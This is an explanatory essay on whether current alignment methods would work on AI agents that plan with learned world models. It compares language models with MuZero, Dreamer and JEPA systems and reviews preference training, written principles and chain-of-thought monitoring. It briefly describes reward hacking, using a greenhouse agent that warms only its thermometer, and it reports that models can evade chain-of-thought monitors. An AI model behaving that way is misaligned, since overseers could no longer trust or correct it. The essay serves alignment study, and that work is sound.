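# Are alignment methods ready for AI built on world models and planning?

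## What are world models and planning agents?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Researchers developed most current methods on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which first learn to imitate human text. Some researchers expect the leading systems of the future to be agents that plan using a learned world model. The world model predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action, and the agent uses these predictions to plan towards an explicit objective. Whether today's methods would still work on such an agent depends on how it learns and how it chooses what to do.

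### Predicting text and choosing actions

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It writes an answer by adding that token to the text and predicting again (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). The model learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. The finished model can write out a plan and reason about it at length, but it has no separate part that holds the objective or predicts what each possible action would lead to.

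A planning agent has a world model that makes predictions, an objective that scores them, and a planner that searches for actions that score well. An engineer can replace the objective and keep the world model. In a language model, one network does any predicting and choosing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, calls the language model both policy and world model.

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs an action. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and the agent tries to maximise it. Some engineers use a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent minimises it. Since a reward covers only one moment, many agents also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates the future reward or cost from a given situation. These calculations usually use a latent state, the list of numbers a world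 model uses internally to represent the situation.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, can be model-free or model-based. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes model-free agents as estimating a good policy or value function directly from their interactions with the environment, and model-based agents as first learning a model of the environment and then planning with it. For example, a model-free agent that runs the heating in a greenhouse would try heater settings over many nights and keep those that earned high reward, without learning to predict the temperature. A model-based agent would learn how the temperature responds to the heater and use that to calculate which setting to choose.

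Two failures matter throughout alignment. Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. For example, the greenhouse agent might blow warm air at the thermometer while the tomatoes freeze. Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. Even with a correct reward, an agent trained only on winter nights, when warmer was nearly always better, might learn the wrong goal and keep heating in July.

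### One planning cycle in a greenhouse

Suppose the greenhouse stands at 16 °C at dusk and the grower wants it at 20 °C. The heater has three settings: off (0), low (1) and full (2). To keep the arithmetic readable, the latent state s is a single number, the temperature; in a real system it would be a long list of numbers without labels. From past nights the world model has learned that the greenhouse loses one degree an hour and that each step of the heater adds two. With a for the heater setting, that gives

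s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) = s(t) − 1 + 2a(t).

The grower sets the cost of each hour as how far the temperature is from 20 °C at the end of that hour, plus the heater setting, to account for the price of fuel. One planning cycle then runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the observation, here a thermometer reading, into the starting state, s(0) = 16.
2. The planner proposes several action sequences, each covering the next three hours.
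3. The world model predicts the states that would follow from each sequence, taking every prediction as the starting point of the next.
4. The cost function scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The agent carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence and discards the rest.
6. An hour later it reads the thermometer again and starts over.

| Plan | Heater settings | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Degrees from 20 | Fuel | Total cost |
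|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low, low, low | 17, 18, 19 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B | full, low, off | 19, 20, 19 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | off, off, off | 15, 14, 13 | 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 | 0 | 18 |

Plans A and B burn the same fuel, but B warms the house sooner, so the agent chooses B and turns the heater to full. Suppose the night is windy and an hour later the thermometer reads 18 °C instead of the 19 °C the model predicted. The agent plans again from 18 °C, so the error doesn't carry over into the next plan. Prediction errors accumulate as a plan looks further ahead, so the system in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) carries out only the first few planned actions before planning again. Control engineers call this procedure model predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s, but now a neural network learns the model from data.

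With three settings and three hours there are only 27 possible plans, and a computer could check them all. Over twelve hours there are 531,441. Planners therefore search selectively. Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of random plans, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from plans near those. Another method calculates how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and adjusts the actions to lower it.

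Plan B switches the heater off in the third hour because the sum doesn't include any costs after that hour. A critic can help by estimating the cost of the rest of the night. A variant of B that leaves the heater on low in the last hour costs 6 instead of 5, and ends at 21 °C instead of 19 °C. If the critic estimates the remaining cost at 5 starting from 19 °C and 3 starting from 21 °C, the totals become 10 for B and 9 for the variant, so the variant wins. The choice then depends on a learned estimate, and an error in that estimate could lead the planner to choose the worse plan.

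The sum includes only temperature and fuel, which the grower uses as proxies for a healthy crop at a fair price. The planner would also choose a plan that warmed only the thermometer, if it found one and the world model predicted the effect on the reading.

### Four designs

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built at DeepMind to play board games and Atari video games, chooses its moves by tree search. It uses three neural networks. The first turns the current position into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next state and the immediate reward. The third takes any hidden state and estimates its value and which moves are promising. MuZero uses these networks to build a tree of possible futures, running 800 simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in Atari, and favours the moves that the search visited most often. In training,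 the networks learn to match the actual rewards and the improved estimates that the search produced, so each round of search starts from better estimates than the last.

MuZero is not given the rules of chess or Go. Its hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so someone inspecting the model may not find a representation of the real board. The experiments also show that planning can be hard to distinguish from a learned habit. In Atari games, MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which meant using its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had by then internalised the benefits of search.

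Dreamer agents rely on that kind of internalised skill from the start. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), has a world model, a critic and an actor, which is its policy. The world model generates 16-step sequences of imagined experience in latent states. The actor trains on these, and the critic estimates the reward that would follow after the sixteenth step. When the agent acts for real, it draws each action straight from the actor, with no lookahead. A greenhouse version would train on thousands of imagined nights and then act without comparing plans, so the grower would have no table of scored plans to read.

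Dreamer 4's training is closer to a language model's. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes three phases. First, the world model learns to predict Minecraft video. Next, the same network learns to predict the human players' actions and the rewards that followed. Finally, the policy learns by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the humans. The resulting agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the actual game during training. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that the world model was trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, and likens the method to that of language models, in which pretraining on a large and varied body of human data is followed by reinforcement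 learning on experience the model generates. A world-model agent can thus start from human behaviour, though DreamerV3 had already obtained diamonds without human data.

Both Dreamer versions train their representations partly by reconstructing the input images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, doesn't reconstruct images and predicts only latent states. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) justify this in *V-JEPA 2* on the grounds that the path of a moving object is predictable and worth representing, while the exact position of every blade of grass in a field is neither. During training, the program hides parts of a video, and a predictor has to predict the representation of the hidden parts. If the encoder gives every input the same representation, the prediction is always right but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work of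 building a JEPA goes into preventing it. Maes and colleagues do so by adding a second term to the training loss that forces the representations to spread out in a bell curve.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of anyone's actions. Assran and colleagues then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor that takes actions as input, using less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. An operator gives the system a picture of the desired result. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), which reports its own trials of the system, describes how the planner samples action sequences, runs each through the predictor and scores it, usually by the distance between the predicted latent state and that of the picture. In a greenhouse, the picture might show healthy tomatoes. The objective would then be the distance between two lists of numbers whose meaning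 nobody assigned, with no explicit term for temperature.

Planning in latent states is much faster than planning by generating pixels. V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds per action, while a planner that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions, according to the review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Sixteen seconds would be fast enough for controlling a greenhouse but is slow for a robot's hand. According to the same review, the drawback of planning in latent states is that the model produces no readable picture of what it predicts.

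Interactive video models are at the other end of the range. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame, responding to navigation commands, an agent's actions and events that a user types in. A person can watch the output. But Genie has no objective and no planner; a person or another program supplies the actions, so it is an environment in which an agent might train. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, who also work at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2025 that models of this kind still struggled with the precise physics of objects in contact and often needed many processors to run one scene in real time.

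### A loose term

Researchers call all four designs "world models", along with many other systems. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term refers fairly precisely to a learned model of how states change, together with a predictor of reward. Researchers now also use it for video generators that do not represent actions, simulators for medicine and climate science, and language models whose internal representations may or may not capture cause and effect.

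*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, broadly defines a world model as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with finite computing power. Taken literally, this would exclude MuZero, because chess is not a physical system. The paper later comes closer to common usage, proposing to reserve the name for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how that state changes over time and, where relevant, under intervention, and make testable predictions. On this stricter reading, a world model is a learned component that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. MuZero's model qualifies, as do Dreamer's and the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. A program that only continues a video clip convincingly may not qualify, because the video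 can look right even when the physics is wrong.

The team also adopts a division by function from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. A renderer produces what an observer would see, a simulator tracks how the underlying state evolves, and a planner picks actions by comparing futures. Under this division, Genie 3 is mainly a renderer. A JEPA is mainly a simulator, but coupling it to an objective extends it towards planning. The greenhouse agent needs a simulator and a planner but no renderer.

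### LeCun's six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, combined these pieces into a design for a complete agent, which he later called objective-driven AI. The position paper contains no experiments, and LeCun writes that almost all of its ideas had appeared before. The design divides the agent into six modules.

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
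- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, ideally several plausible ones, since the world is only partly predictable.
- The cost module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort" in any state, actual or predicted.
- The actor proposes action sequences, improves them against the predicted cost, and sends the first action to the motors or, in a greenhouse, to the heater.
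- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand.

The cost module matters most for alignment. It calculates the cost of a state as the sum of two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The first is the intrinsic cost, which the designers build in and which learning may not alter. LeCun insists on this so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. The second is the trainable critic, which learns from stored states to predict future intrinsic cost. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms. The configurator sets the weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times, which means the relative importance of the intrinsic terms can change even though the terms themselves are fixed. LeCun's later lectures add guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to rule out harmful plans.

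LeCun lists four ways to give an agent its behaviour. Designers can program it directly, specify an objective, train a policy to copy an expert, or infer an objective from what experts do. He considers specifying an objective much simpler than programming every behaviour, and also more robust, because the agent can adapt when conditions change. That seems right as engineering, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how good the objective is, and a sensible objective can easily leave out what its author cared about, as in the greenhouse example.

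The agent can run the full planning cycle (Mode-2) or let a policy react immediately, without consulting the world model or the cost module (Mode-1). Because planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, LeCun has the policy learn to imitate the results of planning until a skill becomes automatic. A mature agent of this design would plan some actions and take others by reflex, and the cost module would check only the planned ones before they happen.

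LeCun wants planning agents to rely little on reinforcement learning. In his scheme, the cost function is known and the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how changing an action would change the cost. As Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, the agent therefore doesn't need to act in the real world to find out what an action would cost. In his 2024 lecture, LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. David Silver and Richard Sutton, among others, take nearly the opposite view and put learning from reward and experience at the centre.

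Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) left much of the blueprint unresolved. The open problems it listed included how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory. LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote four years later, has an encoder, a predictor, a cost that measures the distance to a goal image, and a search over actions. It has no configurator, and its cost has no critic or built-in drives.

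## Will such systems replace language models?

Nobody has yet built LeCun's complete agent, and language models still lead the field. Their lead could develop in three ways, and arguments about alignment often go wrong because each side assumes a different outcome.

Under continuation, the leading systems remain language models. Developers improve them with more computing power, more reinforcement learning and better memory, and any planning happens in the text a model writes while it reasons. Under absorption, the leading systems keep a language model at their centre, and developers add a part trained to predict the results of actions and a planner that uses it. Under replacement, the leading systems learn mostly from video, sensors or their own trial and error, and text becomes at most a way to give them instructions.

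A language model trained with a very long course of reinforcement learning falls somewhere between a continuation of today's language models and a replacement for them. The field could also use different systems for different kinds of work, such as planning agents to run warehouses and language models to write software. Developers would then need alignment methods for both.

### The case against learning from text

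LeCun's argument starts with data. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he doesn't think they lead to real intelligence. In lectures he has estimated that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, while a four-year-old has already taken in about a thousand trillion bytes by sight.

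Byte counts overstate the difference between visual data and text, because one second of vision looks much like the next. LeCun replies that a learner can exploit this redundancy, since it makes the hidden part of a scene predictable. Even if he is right about the data, developers can train language models on video too, so the argument supports absorption into language models about as much as replacement of them. LeCun's case for replacement also depends on his claim about JEPAs, that predicting latent states works better than predicting pixels or tokens.

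Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. In a 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience", he and Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their own actions, adapting over months or years. World models are also central to their plan.

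AlphaZero is the obvious precedent, since it reached superhuman play by learning from games against itself. But Go has a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner, which most human work lacks. Language models also learn by methods other than imitation, so Silver's objection applies more to their pretraining than to the finished systems of 2026.

Sutton has since cofounded his own company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. The podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives his estimate that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. It also outlines his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is right, a planner with a frozen world model has the same problem as a frozen language model.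 LeCun, Silver and Sutton agree that imitating text is not enough, but the success of one of their designs would be little evidence about the others.

### The money

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised a $1.03 billion seed round at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company starts from fundamental research and could not release a product in three months, as an ordinary start-up might. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding, which is a reason to treat the label with some caution.

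Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Neither Ineffable nor AMI Labs appears to have announced a product or a further funding round by the end of November 2026.

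These sums show that serious investors think a shift is possible, though not necessarily likely, since a seed round can make sense even when success is unlikely if the potential return is large enough. The money makes the question easier to settle, because both companies can now test their ideas at a scale few university groups could afford.

### What planning agents can do

The best results so far come from robot arms, video games and simulators. In laboratories where it had not trained, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Dreamer 4 obtained a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of its Minecraft games but a diamond in only 0.7%. Genie 3, which generates an environment rather than acting in one, keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes.

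The largest recent improvement came in October 2026, when *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) changed how a JEPA finds its plans. LeWorldModel starts its search from random action sequences, most of which are useless when a robot has to grip or push something. LeWAM trains one network both to predict the next latent state and to generate actions like those in its recordings. The planner starts from these generated actions and adjusts each candidate to bring the predicted final state closer to a picture of the goal. LeWAM produces about 32 times as many plans per second as LeWorldModel.

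| Simulated test | Earlier JEPA | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Contact-rich tasks (gripping, pushing, hanging) | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| "Transport", the hardest of these for the earlier model | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| Long-horizon versions of four tasks | 10.9% | 46.2% |

These gains are large, but the problems are small. In most of the tests, the goal was 25 time steps away and the agent had 50 actions to reach it; in the long-horizon versions, the goal was 100 steps away. Each task needed its own model of about 17 million parameters and a picture of the desired result. Much of the improvement also comes from copying. On four of the tasks, the network's proposed actions succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning, and planning raised that rate further.

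Fu and colleagues also tried LeWAM on physical robots, where it executed its proposed actions without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials over three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a robot controller descended from a vision-language model. With so few trials, it is hard to rank the three systems. None of them was planning, so the comparison doesn't show whether planning would help on a real robot. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents a different system that is also called LeWAM. Its conclusion lists real-world data as the next step and two problems to fix, slow planning and the need for a goal at run time.

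LeCun himself, with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku, described a deeper limit in a November 2026 preprint on counterfactuals, summarised in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026). They prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot determine what a different action would have led to under the same unknown disturbance, however much data it has. After a cold night in the greenhouse, such a model couldn't tell whether the heater setting or the wind was to blame. Their remedy combines the observed outcome, which carries information about the disturbance, with the model's predictions for other actions. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation the model could explain from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. The remedy only works under certain physical and mathematical conditions, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Earlier preprints from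 the same circle had found current world models brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

### What language models did in 2026

Critics often say that language models can't explore a new situation, work out how it behaves and plan accordingly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests almost exactly this ability. It puts an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to discover the rules and even the goal, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

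In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the ARC-AGI-3 test and 99.9% on another. Both versions use the same games but differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information the model retains between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

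Memory made a large difference to scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% inside the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol finished all six levels with its reasoning retained, although no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

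Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many reports cite. That is still a very large jump between two models of the same year. The higher figure can be defended on the grounds that a person playing a game doesn't forget their reasoning after each move, but one can also object that OpenAI's model was helped by software fitted to it. This dispute matters little for the question of design, because both harnesses supply memory and neither adds a separately trained world model or a search over actions.

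ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic world model. It wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. So a language model given no world model built one in writing and used it to plan. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra a "meaningful step change", though his comment appeared in OpenAI's own launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

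Mathematics bears more directly on Silver's claim that human knowledge sets a ceiling. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open since 1859. Anthropic had reportedly cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is a commentator's account and deserves caution until number theorists confirm that the statement checked in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. If the account holds up, a system first trained to imitate human text helped find a proof no human knew.

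None of this applies to the tasks on which JEPAs do best. ARC-AGI-3 games have discrete moves and simple rules, but a written list of rules would poorly predict how a cup slips in a robot's gripper. Each approach has its strongest results on tests that researchers have rarely run on the other.

### A theorem about capable agents

The two designs also seem less distinct in theory than they do in diagrams. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture.

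The proof makes three assumptions. The environment is a fully observed Markov process, meaning that the agent sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the state. And the agent's regret is bounded: for every goal g in a large set, its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance by at most a fixed fraction δ. In symbols,

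P(success | agent, g) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P(success | g) of any policy.

A goal can be as simple as steering the environment into a certain state, but the set also includes goals that combine simple ones into long sequences or alternatives.

Such goals let an outsider infer the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose the greenhouse is at 16 °C, and an hour of low heat has a 70% chance of warming it to 17 °C, because draughts sometimes interfere. The grower gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can first open a vent, and then the warming must work more than k times in ten such hours, or it can first close the vent, and then the warming must work at most k times. When k is 6, a competent agent opens the vent, because the warming has a 65% chance of working more than 6 times. When k is 7, it closes the vent, because the warming has a 62% chance of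 working at most 7 times. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the grower can infer that the agent puts the probability at about 0.7, without looking inside the agent.

Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model. The estimate is more precise when the goals are longer, such as a hundred hours instead of ten, and less precise when the agent is less competent, since it may choose wrongly when the two options are nearly even. Under the theorem, the accuracy of the hidden model therefore depends on how well the agent performs and how long its goals are. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent can do well without predicting anything further ahead.

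If a language-model agent ever meets these conditions, it contains a world model, even if nobody set out to train one. Keeping language models and replacing them would then both lead to agents with world models, and the agents would differ in degree, in how separate and explicit those models are. Astra's written rules are an informal example of such a model.

However, the theorem's conditions are demanding. Real workplaces are only partly observable, and current agents still fail at tasks close to ones they can do, so nobody can assume that they meet the regret bound. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent searches through its model before it acts, or whether an engineer could find the model in the network's internal numbers. Engineers still know which network in a Dreamer agent makes the predictions and can test it alone, whereas they would have to extract a language model's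 predictions one question at a time, using a procedure like the vent experiment.

### Signs of merging, and what experts think

Some recent systems already combine the designs. In September 2026 World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, released a world model that handles text, images, video and 3D scenes in one network. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an autoregressive diffusion transformer, meaning it generates what comes next from everything before it, much as a language model does. In November the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written description of an action and predicts the result as video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). A language model could use PAN 2 as a simulator by writing the descriptions and processing the resulting video. Neither system is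 an agent, but both would be convenient parts for a system built around a language model to absorb.

The best-known survey on the question predates all of these results. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence, 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was about scaling, though people often cite the figure as a forecast that language models will be replaced. Someone who expects language models to gain a world model and a better memory could give the same answer as someone who expects them to disappear. The wording also doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning on top of a language model counts as a current approach.

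Newer evidence consists mostly of individual opinions. In November 2026, Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind published an essay on the routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including a change of paradigm. According to the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he lists continual learning, building world models, decision-making and forming new concepts as weak points of current systems, and finds no consensus on whether developers can fix them within existing architectures. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that world models could be the future of AI but that cost and technical hurdles hold them back. Ilya Sutskever and Jerry Tworek, both formerly of OpenAI, have started companies to look for new approaches. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and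 OpenAI, still expect much more progress from language models.

Nearly all of these people have a company or research programme that depends on the answer, so their opinions are better evidence that the question is open than of what the answer will be. The technical results are more informative, and at the end of 2026 they support continuation for work done on a computer. The robot controllers and new world models suggest that absorption has begun. Replacement has serious arguments and funding, but its supporters have yet to show one planning agent that learns many different tasks with a single model and competes with language models on the tests used to evaluate language models.

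## Which alignment methods depend on language?

Today's alignment methods depend on language in two ways. People use it to give instructions and read a system's reasons, and language models get their concepts and habits from being trained on it. Engineers can add a language interface to almost any system after it is built. For example, a speech program in the greenhouse could turn "a bit warmer tonight" into a new target temperature. But the planner behind it would still have no concept of a ruined crop or an injured worker unless its own training had supplied one. Each method therefore has to be checked for both kinds of dependence.

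### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

None of these steps requires text, and the method is older than today's chatbots. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The agents had no language model and were not pretrained on human text.

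Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, applied the idea to an agent that plans. Their reward model gives each step of a clip a number, and R is the sum of these numbers. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose a grower compares two nights in the greenhouse, and the reward model gives them totals of 2 and 1. The formula predicts a 73% chance that the grower prefers the first. If the grower picks the second, training raises the second night's total relative to the first's.

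The agent in the experiment drove a car in a racing game, using images of the track. Kazantzidis and colleagues first trained a world model on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and compared 500 pairs of clips from these imagined drives, which took a little over an hour. The planner used a reward model trained on these comparisons to choose actions in the actual game.

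The agent never drove on the game's grass during training, because it trained entirely inside the world model. A model-free agent that learned from the game's own reward drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps before it reached its best performance. In some test drives, the preference-trained planner nearly matched that agent's score without receiving the game's reward. Asking the person for comparisons was also a better use of their time than asking them to label single moments as good, neutral or unsafe.

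However, preferences alone did not clearly make the car safer, so Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked for a reason with each choice. If the person rejected a clip because it was unsafe, the training label for the other clip was 1. If both clips were safe and one was merely better, the label was 0.75. With a label of 0.75, training stops widening the gap between the two clips' totals once the better clip's total is about 1.1 higher, while with a label of 1 it keeps widening the gap. With these labels, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass, but it also scored lower.

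Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that the safety comparisons influence training more than the other comparisons do. They present this as proof that reward models trained this way put safety first, but it doesn't guarantee what the finished planner will do. In tests, the method failed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The car also drove much worse when the colours of both the road and the grass changed, most likely because the reward model had learned to favour grey over green. One labeller supplied most of the answers, and each version had only ten test drives.

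A more basic limit is that people can only judge what they can see. This world model had a decoder, which a JEPA lacks, to turn latent states back into images. With a JEPA, a developer could instead ask people to compare camera footage and train the reward model on the latent states of that footage. But the planner would then apply the reward model to predicted states, which no person had seen or judged.

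### Training on written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. The language model uses the list to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgements train the reward model.

This depends on language in both ways. The principles are text, and a model can apply a rule such as "do not help to deceive a customer" only because it has learned from human writing what deceiving a customer involves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes a related technique. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about a certain kind of AI character, then rewarded some of that character's traits, and the model acquired the others too. The post expresses the hope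 that, by rewarding good traits that are easy to check, developers could also instil ones that are hard to check. Developers couldn't try this with a system that doesn't learn from documents.

For a planner over latent states, someone has to turn each principle into a score. In the harder version of the driving game, for example, the person gives the most serious reason for rejecting a clip, and a crash with another car can count for more than a pothole, a pothole more than grass, and grass more than slow driving. This ranking works like a short constitution, but the person applies it and the planner receives only numbers. Kazantzidis and colleagues also noticed that sharply lowering the weight of one objective could harm another that depended on it.

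A language model could replace the person and judge the clips against longer written rules. The understanding of the rules would then be in the language model, and the planner would have only as much of it as the reward model learned from its judgments.

### Reading the system's reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works on a problem. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad intentions before or soon after the model acts on them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training reasoning models as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already had. So the method relies on pretraining as well as on the text interface, because the reasoning is readable as a result of the model having learned to write from people.

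According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect partly because models wrote down their misaligned reasoning. Readable reasoning is also becoming less reliable for detecting misalignment in language models. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

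A planner can produce a different kind of record, like the table of greenhouse plans. Anyone can read that table because its states are temperatures. A JEPA's table would hold unlabelled numbers, so it would show which plan scored best but not what that plan would do to the tomatoes. Dreamer agents would leave no such record.

Developers could try to translate the numbers into words. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) connects a language model to the features of a V-JEPA video encoder, which hold useful information. A simple classifier using these features could tell whether a video was playing forward or backward with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 65.3% using features from SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text.

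But a fluent description may be inaccurate. A language model or image decoder attached to a world model has learned content of its own, and nobody can cleanly separate that content from what the world model contributed. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem. For example, a language model that has read a lot about greenhouses might describe healthy tomatoes even if the latent state contained nothing about them. Chains of thought are useful because the model does some of its work in the text itself, and adding a language interface to a world model doesn't restore that.

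### Testing behaviour with prompts

Testers can put a language model in almost any situation by describing it, so a new test can require as little as a paragraph of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests with challenging prompts, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, a broken search tool, and bait the model is supposed to leave alone. These tests use language mainly as an interface, but pretraining also matters because the model has to make sense of a situation it has only read about.

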